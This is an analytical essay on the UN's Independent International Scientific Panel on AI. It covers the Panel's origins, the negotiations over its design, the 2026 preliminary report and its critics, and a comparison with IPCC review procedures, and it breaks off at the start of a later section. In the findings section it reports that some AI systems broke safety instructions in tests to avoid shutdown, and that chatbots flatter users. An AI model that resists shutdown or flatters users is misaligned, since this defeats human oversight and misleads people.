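# The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: whether a body modelled on the IPCC changes what governments do

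## What is the UN's scientific panel on AI?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who review the evidence on AI for the world's governments. The United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created it in August 2025. Its members took up their posts in February 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Panel does not make or enforce rules, so any influence it has on governments has to come mainly through its scientific assessments.

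A scientific assessment is an organised expert judgement of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers. It differs from a research paper, which reports a new finding, and from an ordinary literature review, which specialists write for other specialists. Assessors read studies that may contradict one another, judge how much weight each deserves, and explain what conclusions follow and how certain they are. The Panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), describes the task as "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

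The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. The IPCC assesses published research on climate change rather than doing its own. Scientists write its reports, but governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* places the Panel in the same tradition, though the Panel works faster and gives governments a much smaller role. Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he writes about the Panel's origins as a participant.

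### From an "IPCC for AI" to resolution 79/325

Calls for an "IPCC for AI" are older than the UN process. In 2018 France and Canada announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. Those plans led to the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, which had 15 founding members and did not claim to speak to every government.

The Panel grew out of a UN advisory body. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, traces that body to Secretary-General António Guterres's 2020 plan for digital cooperation. Guterres convened the body in 2023 as a temporary group of experts on international AI governance. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the group finished its work in 2024 with the report *Governing AI for Humanity*, in which it proposed both a scientific panel and a worldwide dialogue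 on AI.

In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact committed them to creating both proposed bodies but left the terms of reference to later talks. Costa Rica and Spain led those talks in New York from January 2025, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting terms by consensus, as resolution 79/325, on 26 August.

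### What the resolution orders

The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

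The Panel must issue one summary report a year. It may also issue thematic briefs, short papers on a single pressing issue, whenever it thinks them necessary. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. At one such session, on 19 June 2026, the EU's delegate said that EU members looked forward to the first report (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2026). The mandate excludes military uses of AI, which leaves autonomous weapons, for instance, to other forums.

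The Panel's yearly report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it may describe a problem and the options for dealing with it but may not recommend what governments should do. For example, it could report that outside testers find faults in AI models that developers miss, but could not urge a government to make outside testing compulsory. Many diplomats regard this limit as a strength. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a meeting held a week before the Panel's members were appointed, where participants repeatedly said the Panel's value lay in clarifying risks, opportunities and trade-offs. They also said a report could fail by hedging so heavily that nobody can act on it or by claiming more certainty than the evidence supports.

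The Panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The same resolution created the Dialogue, which, like the Panel, cannot regulate. The Dialogue's first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

The Panel's mandate makes it less secure than the UN's description of it as a "standing" mechanism suggests. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue its terms as early as the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Its secretariat must work within existing UN resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations.

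The UN also presents the Panel as an "early-warning system". The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), an outline circulated by the two lead negotiators in February 2025, proposed that the Panel look for new developments, offer early warnings and start targeted research on gaps in countries' capacity. The final resolution includes none of these tasks. The Panel can still warn governments, but only by drawing on existing research.

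### The dispute over design

Negotiators disagreed most about how closely governments should be involved in the scientists' work. Oweke describes the dilemma. Governments tend to trust a body that responds to their priorities and represents their circumstances, and they may ignore one that does not. But a body that governments can steer loses scientific credibility, so they no longer have a reason to consult it.

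Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77, says developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. The bloc had initially asked for more. Its statement of 19 February 2025 proposed a structure "akin to the IPCC", with a plenary of government representatives at the top, a bureau elected by member states, and independent experts in working groups below (Group of 77, 2025). The bloc also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. Richer countries, by Oweke's account, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

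The drafts moved back and forth between these positions. Costa Rica and Spain issued the first full text on 19 March. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a notice from CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks, describes the two committees it proposed. The Secretary-General would have appointed an expert committee of 20 to run the work, and the General Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of 40 to contribute to it. Both would have consisted of individuals rather than states.

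In April 2025, three political scientists working with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed turning that second tier into a council of governments (Morse, Trager and Lall, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The General Assembly would elect 40 member states to the council for three-year terms. The council would approve the slate of experts, none of whom could have direct ties to industry or government, and later the annual report. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote to the report, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority.

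Morse and colleagues drew on the practice of the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council of 36 states appoints its expert commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board of 35 approves safety standards. They argued that governments that had backed a report would publicise it and be more likely to use it. They chose voting over the IPCC's consensus rule because a yearly report on a fast-moving subject leaves little time to settle one country's objection to a sentence. The proposal protects the experts from a single objector but less well from a bloc, since 27 states out of 40 could have rewritten a scientific finding over the objections of the experts who made it.

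The next official draft, of 15 May, proposed a different kind of government body, a "Plenary on AI". CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes it as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input. The Plenary would also have elected half of a 20-person committee that would appoint the Panel's members, and the Secretary-General would have named the other half of the committee.

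This was the high point of formal government involvement, and it lasted less than three weeks. The June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dropped both the Plenary and the appointment committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a list of 40 people and the General Assembly would appoint them. Negotiators then argued over smaller points of control. The June text asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates whom member states nominated. The United Nations' draft of 17 July 2025 left the phrase out, and the final resolution restored it.

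Governments' influence is therefore limited to proposing candidates, voting on the list and giving the co-chairs their views at the update sessions. They have no say over the text of a report. They also left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure, whereas in the IPCC the plenary of governments sets them. Oweke says negotiators left the rules out because they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

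Governments argued much less about limiting technology companies' influence. Companies fund much of AI research, and governments wanted experts whom commercial interests could not sway. Oweke questions whether they can achieve this, given that four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Governments were also wary of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money. Oweke reports that governments declined to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and asked for support from across the UN system instead. That office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies, although the UN says it neither directs the scientific work nor reviews the findings.

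Negotiators also argued over what should happen after the Panel reports, which matters at least as much for its influence. Each revision of the text weakened the link between the Panel's evidence and any collective decision. Under the United Nations' draft of 24 June 2025, governments would have prepared a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, taking account of the first two Dialogues. The July draft replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls this the most significant change from the July draft and notes that the earlier proposal for a resolution had been contentious.

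### The vote on the members

The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus in August 2025, but it did not reach consensus on the panel's members. The UN's summary of the August meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records no American objection to the AI resolution, although the US delegate forced a vote on an unrelated text the same morning. On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 names. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, and another 72 member states not voting.

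Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, objected to the Panel itself as well as to the list of members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), an official summary of the meeting, reports that she called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), she also said that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Guterres said that the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, after an independent review by two UN agencies and the UN's office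 for digital technologies. The resolution gives the Panel no authority that a government could cede to it, so the American fear makes more sense as one about influence over the international agenda.

Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated, citing his close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and a possible conflict of interest. Because the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39, and it abstained. The UN summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

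China voted in favour and asked the Panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". It also wanted the reports to reflect countries at different stages of development. The European Union welcomed the appointments and said the Panel's legitimacy would depend on its scientific excellence and independence, which it called on the members to uphold. Ukraine joined that statement despite abstaining. The Group of 77 (2026) backed the list and regretted that there had been a vote. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

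The supporters thus wanted different things from the Panel, and the country that is home to several of the leading AI developers did not want it to exist. None of them is obliged to act on its findings, so the question, as with the IPCC, is whether the Panel changes governments' decisions or only informs them. A government may change course because of an assessment, or it may cite one to support a decision it had already made, and the two can look identical from outside. Telling them apart requires some idea of what the government would have done without the assessment.

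## How was the preliminary report produced?

Governments have to take most of the Panel's findings on trust, because few have the staff to check the research themselves. How far they can trust the findings depends on how the Panel chose its evidence and wording, who its members are, and who paid for the work. In 2026 the Panel published a report four months after its first meeting.

### Choosing the members

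The UN accepted applications from 25 September 2025, the day it launched the Global Dialogue, until 31 October, and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. According to the United Nations, reviewers assessed every candidate's expertise in AI and related fields, then picked a group that balanced disciplines, genders, regions, and developed and developing countries, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026 (Global Issues, *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*, 2026), and the General Assembly voted on it eight days later. The UN's account leaves out how the reviewers weighed these criteria against each other, so the American complaint about transparency has some merit here.

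The 40 members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The limit of two members per nationality kept the number of US citizens to two, but it does not apply to where members work. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least eight members hold or have held posts at US universities, including nationals of Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These members may know their home countries well, but counting members by nationality overstates how much of the Panel's working experience comes from outside the rich research centres. Members are unpaid, which is easier to accept with a salary from a wealthy university. AEI warned in 2025 that experts in developing countries with few resources might find it hard to take part.

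### Four months of work

The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They still had to write their own rules of procedure, and Oweke explains that this job fell to a bureau of the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. Most members were also new to UN procedure. Their deadline was political because the Panel had to present its findings when the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July.

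In an account of its working methods, the Panel's report of July 2026 lists one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual ones. Ressa told reporters at the launch on 1 July that the members had written the text in about a month and a half, using figures that ran through May (United Nations transcript). They sorted the material into seven subject areas:

- AI science and its likely direction
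- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, whereas the IPCC spends years on drafts and reviews.

The speed at which the report was produced shows in discrepancies between its executive summary and its body. In the summary, the Panel credits automated chemistry laboratories with speeding up materials discovery more than tenfold. In the body, the tenfold gain is in the rate at which the laboratories produce data, and a laboratory can produce data ten times as fast without finding useful materials ten times as fast. The Panel also states in the summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In the body, the figure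 is roughly 60%, applies only to the United States, and counts jobs new since 1940.

Neither slip affects a main conclusion, but many officials will read only the summary. Some have little choice, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page for the *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

The word "preliminary" in the title partly answers complaints of this kind. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) called the report initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report, which the Panel plans to have ready for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

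### Who drafted, edited and paid

All 40 members are joint authors, and the Panel does not attribute sections to individuals. Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution, helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the Panel on substance and to the university on administration. They also had to share their output with the secretariat and keep to its timetable. Nine rapporteurs came from five other UN bodies, including the human rights office and UNESCO. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinated the secretariat.

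The Panel writes that it had "full discretion" over the content, but it does not say how much of the text the support staff wrote. This omission matters more because the report discusses the UN's own plans in two places. The Panel calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and writes that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" poorer countries pool resources.

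Guterres promised when he convened the Panel that its assessments would be independent even of the UN, according to Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks*. Nothing suggests that UN staff inserted either passage, and both are mild. But the case for the fund is open to dispute. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models.

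These passages also come close to the limit on recommendations, and others go further. The Panel writes that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, are a change that "demands action", and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. But at the launch, the co-chairs turned down every request for advice. When a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Guterres did advise governments, telling them "Do not wait" before he left the co-chairs to present the findings.

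The Panel says it could not have done its work without four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund set up by the founder of eBay. Their contributions were partly financial and partly in kind, but the Panel does not state the amounts.

### What the members agreed to

According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus" among the members, and the Panel expects no member to endorse every point. The Panel calls their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". The disclaimer gives no threshold for consensus, so readers cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a particular finding or 30 did.

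Ressa told reporters that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre and away from the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and the minimum that all the members agreed on.

Ressa's description of the report as a "floor" fits a rule of unanimity, which the disclaimer rules out. If every member had to accept every sentence, the report would contain only the warnings that the least worried member was willing to sign. The disclaimer implies that broad agreement was enough, in which case some members lost arguments and some warnings may be stronger than those members would have liked. Members who expect great benefits from AI had to compromise too, so the report may understate the Panel's hopes as much as its fears.

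The need for agreement probably affected the wording of warnings as well as their number. The Panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without giving a probability or date. A member who puts the chance at one in a hundred and another who puts it at one in two could both sign that sentence. A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on precautions would want to know which estimate is closer to the truth, or at least how widely the 40 members' estimates vary.

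Minority views are hard to find in the report, which contains no dissenting notes, no record of votes and no common scale for expressing confidence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain of a "smoothed broad consensus" and point out that the Panel describes its task as documenting disagreements as well as agreement.

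This is only partly fair. The report describes disagreement in the published research, but not among the Panel's own members. It cites both a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also cites economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. Bengio told reporters that some researchers think AI progress has reached a plateau, while others expect it to continue at an exponential rate, and that governments should prepare for both. He did not say how the Panel's members divide on this, and the report does not cover it either.

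Participants at the February 2026 meeting summarised by the United Nations Foundation wanted the Panel to settle in advance who writes, who reviews and who decides. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the council approving the report should aim for consensus and fall back on a two-thirds vote. The Panel could apply the same rule to its own members and publish the losing side's reasons.

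### Findings and gaps

The Panel's main finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in the 16 months to spring 2026. One study the Panel cites found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over a billion people use conversational AI each week, but few countries have much say in its development. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The Panel found benefits where local institutions could support the technology. In India, for example, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that causes blindness, and an existing network of clinics followed up the patients. The harms the Panel describes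 include sexualised deepfakes of children, chatbots that encourage suicidal thinking, and criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. It also reports that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems broke safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, because they may act too late if they wait for strong evidence but have only weak evidence to act on early.

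The Panel also names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It does not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or what will happen to employment. Studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the size of the danger is unclear. There are no standard measurements of AI's environmental costs, the effects of its global supply chain need more study, and nobody has traced how millions of private conversations with chatbots affect a society over time. Perhaps most troubling for governments, the Panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, but has little evidence about which of them work. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a favourable commentary from Shanghai, praises the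 list of gaps as responsible science. That is reasonable, since false confidence would be worse, but the Panel is still less able to compare remedies than to describe the problems governments face.

### Independence from companies and donors

Tucker and colleagues at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism a week after the launch. They argue that the Panel has asked the public to trust its members as scientists when it should have shown why they deserve that trust, though they do not allege that anyone has captured the Panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that first proposed the Panel, so the article is hardly an attack on the idea itself.

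Tucker and colleagues' complaint about members' interests is the easiest to verify. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the report contains no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization, which discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. They note that the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them.

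The official biographies do reveal employers. Four members work for large US technology companies:

| Member | Nationality | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Head of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce, also a professor at Stanford |

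Others hold senior posts at companies elsewhere. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank; Román Orús is chief scientist of Multiverse Computing, which he co-founded; Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS; and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner at Ghamut, an AI services firm. The biographies do not cover shareholdings, research grants or consulting fees, which can also give a university professor a stake in the industry.

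One argument for having such people on the Panel is that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. The United Nations University (2025), which later supplied the Panel's drafting staff, advised scientific bodies to draw on that knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. All members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Four members out of 40 could not win a vote on their own, but a few persistent objectors can have disproportionate influence in a group that works by consensus. Without minutes or a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether that happened.

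The report shows why a recusal rule would help. In a box on open-source AI, the Panel calls Meta's Llama models "powerful" and lists Sberbank's GigaChat among Russian contributions. In the executive summary, its main example of AI's value to science is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system. All three are natural choices, and there is no evidence that Nickel, Neznamov or Barral wrote the passages, but a published recusal rule would let the Panel show that they had not.

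The Panel's funding raises a similar problem. Tucker and colleagues want to know how much each donor gave, in what form and on what conditions. They also find it awkward that a body which warns about rich countries' and companies' power over AI relies on three high-income governments and a fund with roots in technology wealth. (Tech Policy Press, which published their article, discloses that it has also received Omidyar money.) The Fudan commentary accepts the same donor list as a reality of international politics. It argues that the North has a greater duty to pay because it holds most of the money and computing power, provided that its support brings shared ownership and not only its own agenda. The two positions are compatible, since the Panel can disclose how much each donor gave even if those donors had a duty to contribute.

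Ahmed (2026) alleged in *Byline Times* in September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. The allegation rests on one outlet's investigation, and a list of donors alone cannot confirm or refute it.

### Whose evidence, and whose priorities

Tucker and colleagues think the Panel contradicts itself by warning that companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems while relying on what they call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The criticism fits some passages better than others. The Panel took several headline test scores from Epoch AI and its figures on the length of tasks from METR, both research groups outside the companies. But in its box on the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, the Panel cites Anthropic and Mozilla, which had used the model to find faults in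 its Firefox browser. The Panel also reports that developers use AI to write 75% of their new code, a figure that outsiders have little means of checking.

Excluding such material would also have a drawback. Before the Panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, pointed out that accepting only peer-reviewed research rules out the newest information, which companies hold. The Panel could have kept the companies' figures and labelled each one with its source, so that readers could discount those that nobody else had confirmed.

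The choice of topics is also in dispute. Tucker and colleagues think the report emphasises advanced systems and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing AI, and so reflects the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. The report's contents only partly support this view. Of the eight broad findings that open the report, two are mainly about the abilities and behaviour of advanced systems. The others deal with market concentration, unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation and human rights.

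The critics have a stronger case about influence. The Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author is its co-chair Bengio, for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A co-chair may well have written the best source on a subject, but the Panel says only that it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, without explaining how it decided what was pressing.

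A separate objection, in Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), is that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out people, which earlier official definitions did to a lesser degree. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", and in 2023 it dropped "human-defined". The EU's AI Act of 2024 kept the OECD's newer wording but described systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The Panel's definition describes AI systems as ones that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor design.

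Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks such language hides the people responsible. His best example is the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. He argues that companies trained the chatbots on human ratings that rewarded agreeable answers, and that executives then chose to release them. A government that reads the Panel's version might look for a technical fault and overlook the business decision behind it.

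The Panel does name those decisions elsewhere. It traces the main causes of harm to "design and deployment decisions", a line Salvaggio praises, and notes that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio also overstates his case by treating a focus on what systems do as a distraction from who built them. A developer can be responsible for behaviour it did not intend, and regulators need to know both what a system does and who built it. His criticism matters most for countries with no AI researchers of their own, which may copy the Panel's definition into law.

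Tucker and colleagues end with five proposals. The Panel could carry out three on its own: publish its method for weighing evidence and settling disputes, release records of its deliberations, and publish competing views with a stated level of confidence. Members may speak less freely if their governments or employers can read what they said, but summaries without names would reduce that risk. The other two proposals need member states and the UN secretariat to act. One is a standing committee on conflicts of interest, alongside full disclosure of members' interests and donors' terms. The other is a pooled fund in place of individual national donations, with a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. Pooled funding may be the hardest to arrange, because only three of the UN's 193 member states appear on the Panel's list of donors.

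## How does the IPCC write its reports, and what did the Panel do differently?

The IPCC took almost four years to produce the physical science volume it published in August 2021, whereas the Panel's members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half. Much of the IPCC's extra time went on outside review and negotiation with governments. The Panel postponed most of its outside review and, by design, did not negotiate with governments.

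### Outline, authors and drafts

A full IPCC assessment has three main volumes, one from each working group, covering the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of reducing emissions (mitigation). For the sixth assessment, experts discussed the contents at a scoping meeting in 2017, and governments approved a chapter outline for each volume in Montreal that September. Governments thus decided which questions the volumes would answer before the scientists who would write them were chosen.

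Choosing the authors took another four months. According to the IPCC's *Authors* page for the physical science volume, member governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected leadership had six weeks to nominate people. The leaders of the three working groups then selected 234 experts from 64 countries at a two-day meeting in January 2018. Of these, 198 were lead authors of some kind and 36 were review editors, who supervise the handling of comments. About 41% came from developing countries and economies in transition, and 63% had never worked on an IPCC report. The experts were volunteers, like the Panel's members. Governments had more control over the Panel in one respect, since the General Assembly voted on its 40 members, while the full membership of the IPCC does not vote on authors.

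The authors met in person three times in 2018 and 2019, then online because of the pandemic. According to the IPCC's preface, they assessed more than 14,000 publications that had appeared by 31 January 2021, so their newest evidence was six months old when the report was published. Six months is a short time in the study of sea levels, but it can cover more than one generation of AI models. The Panel used figures from as late as about a month before launch, and its work would have been much less useful with a six-month gap.

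### 78,007 comments

Outside experts sent 23,462 comments on the first draft of the 2021 volume. Experts and governments sent 51,387 on the second draft. Governments then sent 3,158 more on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short opening section whose wording they later had to approve. The IPCC counted 78,007 comments in total, from 1,891 individual reviewers and 47 governments, which is nearly 400 for each lead author.

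The 47 governments are fewer than a quarter of the IPCC's 195 members. Reading a draft of some 2,500 pages takes staff with scientific training, which many poorer countries lack, so a review open to all governments still gives more influence to those that have such staff. The Panel would face the same problem if it asked governments for comments, although a shorter report would reduce it.

IPCC review editors are meant to prevent authors from ignoring inconvenient criticism. Each chapter has two to four, who do not help draft it. The IPCC (2024) rules on author roles also require them to make sure that "genuine controversies are reflected adequately" in the text. The Panel's report names nobody with this job. A few editors from outside the 40 members could have told readers whether serious disagreement lay behind the "broad consensus" of the preliminary report, without publishing who had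 said what.

### The glacier error

The IPCC's review system has failed badly at least once. In the fourth assessment's 2007 volume on impacts, authors wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The ice is far too thick to melt that fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by WWF, a conservation group, which had taken it from a magazine article based on an interview with one scientist. Reviewers had questioned the passage in draft, but the authors did not correct it. In January 2010, after weeks of press coverage, the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

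The claim appeared in a regional chapter but not in the Summary for Policymakers, so government delegates had not debated it. Government approval protects only the text that governments read closely, and even there someone still has to check where the numbers came from.

The IPCC invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of leading national science academies, to examine its procedures. The Council published its review at the end of August 2010 (Hicks and Ward). It asked for stronger review editors, more careful statements of uncertainty, and a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC did not have. The resulting changes covered report preparation, the evaluation of uncertainty, the correction of errors, and governance (IPCC, 2026). Governments adopted many of them in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011). They also adopted the IPCC's first conflict-of-interest policy that year, 23 years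 after the IPCC was founded.

The Panel began well by that standard because it had a disclosure rule from the start, but it is behind today's IPCC, which has a standing committee. The IPCC's history also suggests that scientific bodies tend to tighten their rules after an embarrassment, by which time opponents have already used the error against them. Critics of climate science cited the glacier date for years, although it did not affect the evidence that humans were warming the planet.

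### Words for certainty

IPCC authors grade their findings on two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Authors use likelihood when they can estimate a probability. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "more likely than not" above 50%, "unlikely" 33% or less and "very unlikely" 10% or less.

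The 2021 volume uses the second scale to describe the chance that global warming will pass 1.5°C between 2021 and 2040. It rates this "very likely" with very high emissions and "more likely than not" with very low emissions. A minister can learn from those two phrases that warming will probably pass the threshold even if countries cut emissions fast, and that it is close to certain to do so if they act slowly. The minister could not learn this if the volume said only that warming "may" exceed 1.5°C in both cases.

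The scales also let authors report a possibility without vouching for it. During the approval of the 2021 summary, Trinidad and Tobago argued that low confidence was no reason to omit critical information. Small island states cared particularly about the unlikely collapse of ice sheets, because the resulting rise in sea level might submerge them entirely even if other countries could survive it. The same reasoning applies to the Panel's most serious warnings, where the evidence is limited but the possible harm is large.

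The Panel would find it hard to copy the likelihood scale. Climate scientists can run physical models under different assumptions about emissions and compare the results, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop, so a probability would mostly express the members' personal judgement. The confidence scale would be easier to adopt. The Panel could have given a high grade to findings that several independent groups had reproduced and a low one to figures that only a developer had reported. This would also have partly answered the complaint by Tucker and colleagues about the Panel's reliance on companies' evidence.

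### Line by line

Once the final draft is ready, government delegates meet the authors to approve the Summary for Policymakers, which was about 30 pages long in 2021. Delegates must agree to every sentence, a process called line-by-line approval. The IPCC (2024) describes this as a dialogue between the report's writers and its users, and says the authors' presence keeps any changes consistent with the chapters.

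The session on the physical science volume ran online from 26 July to 6 August 2021. *Summary report, 26 July* (2021), by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, puts attendance at about 300 delegates over 11 meeting days. Most days had three plenary sessions of three hours each, with smaller meetings alongside, and many delegates worked more than 13 hours a day. Delegates first commented on a passage in plenary. The authors then left to draft a reply, a smaller group of countries worked on the wording, and the passage returned to plenary for approval.

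Authors can refuse a change that the evidence does not support, even when several governments want it. Germany and several other countries wanted to mention tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change becomes abrupt or irreversible, in the headline statement on long-term changes to oceans and ice. India and Saudi Arabia objected. The authors said the term would not reflect the paragraphs below the headline or the underlying report, and the statement stayed as it was.

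Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, without discussing each line, which means they agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. The authors must then change the chapters wherever these conflict with the approved summary, and in 2021 they submitted a list of such changes with the report. Delegates' wording can therefore enter the scientific text, but only to make it consistent with the summary.

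### What delegates changed

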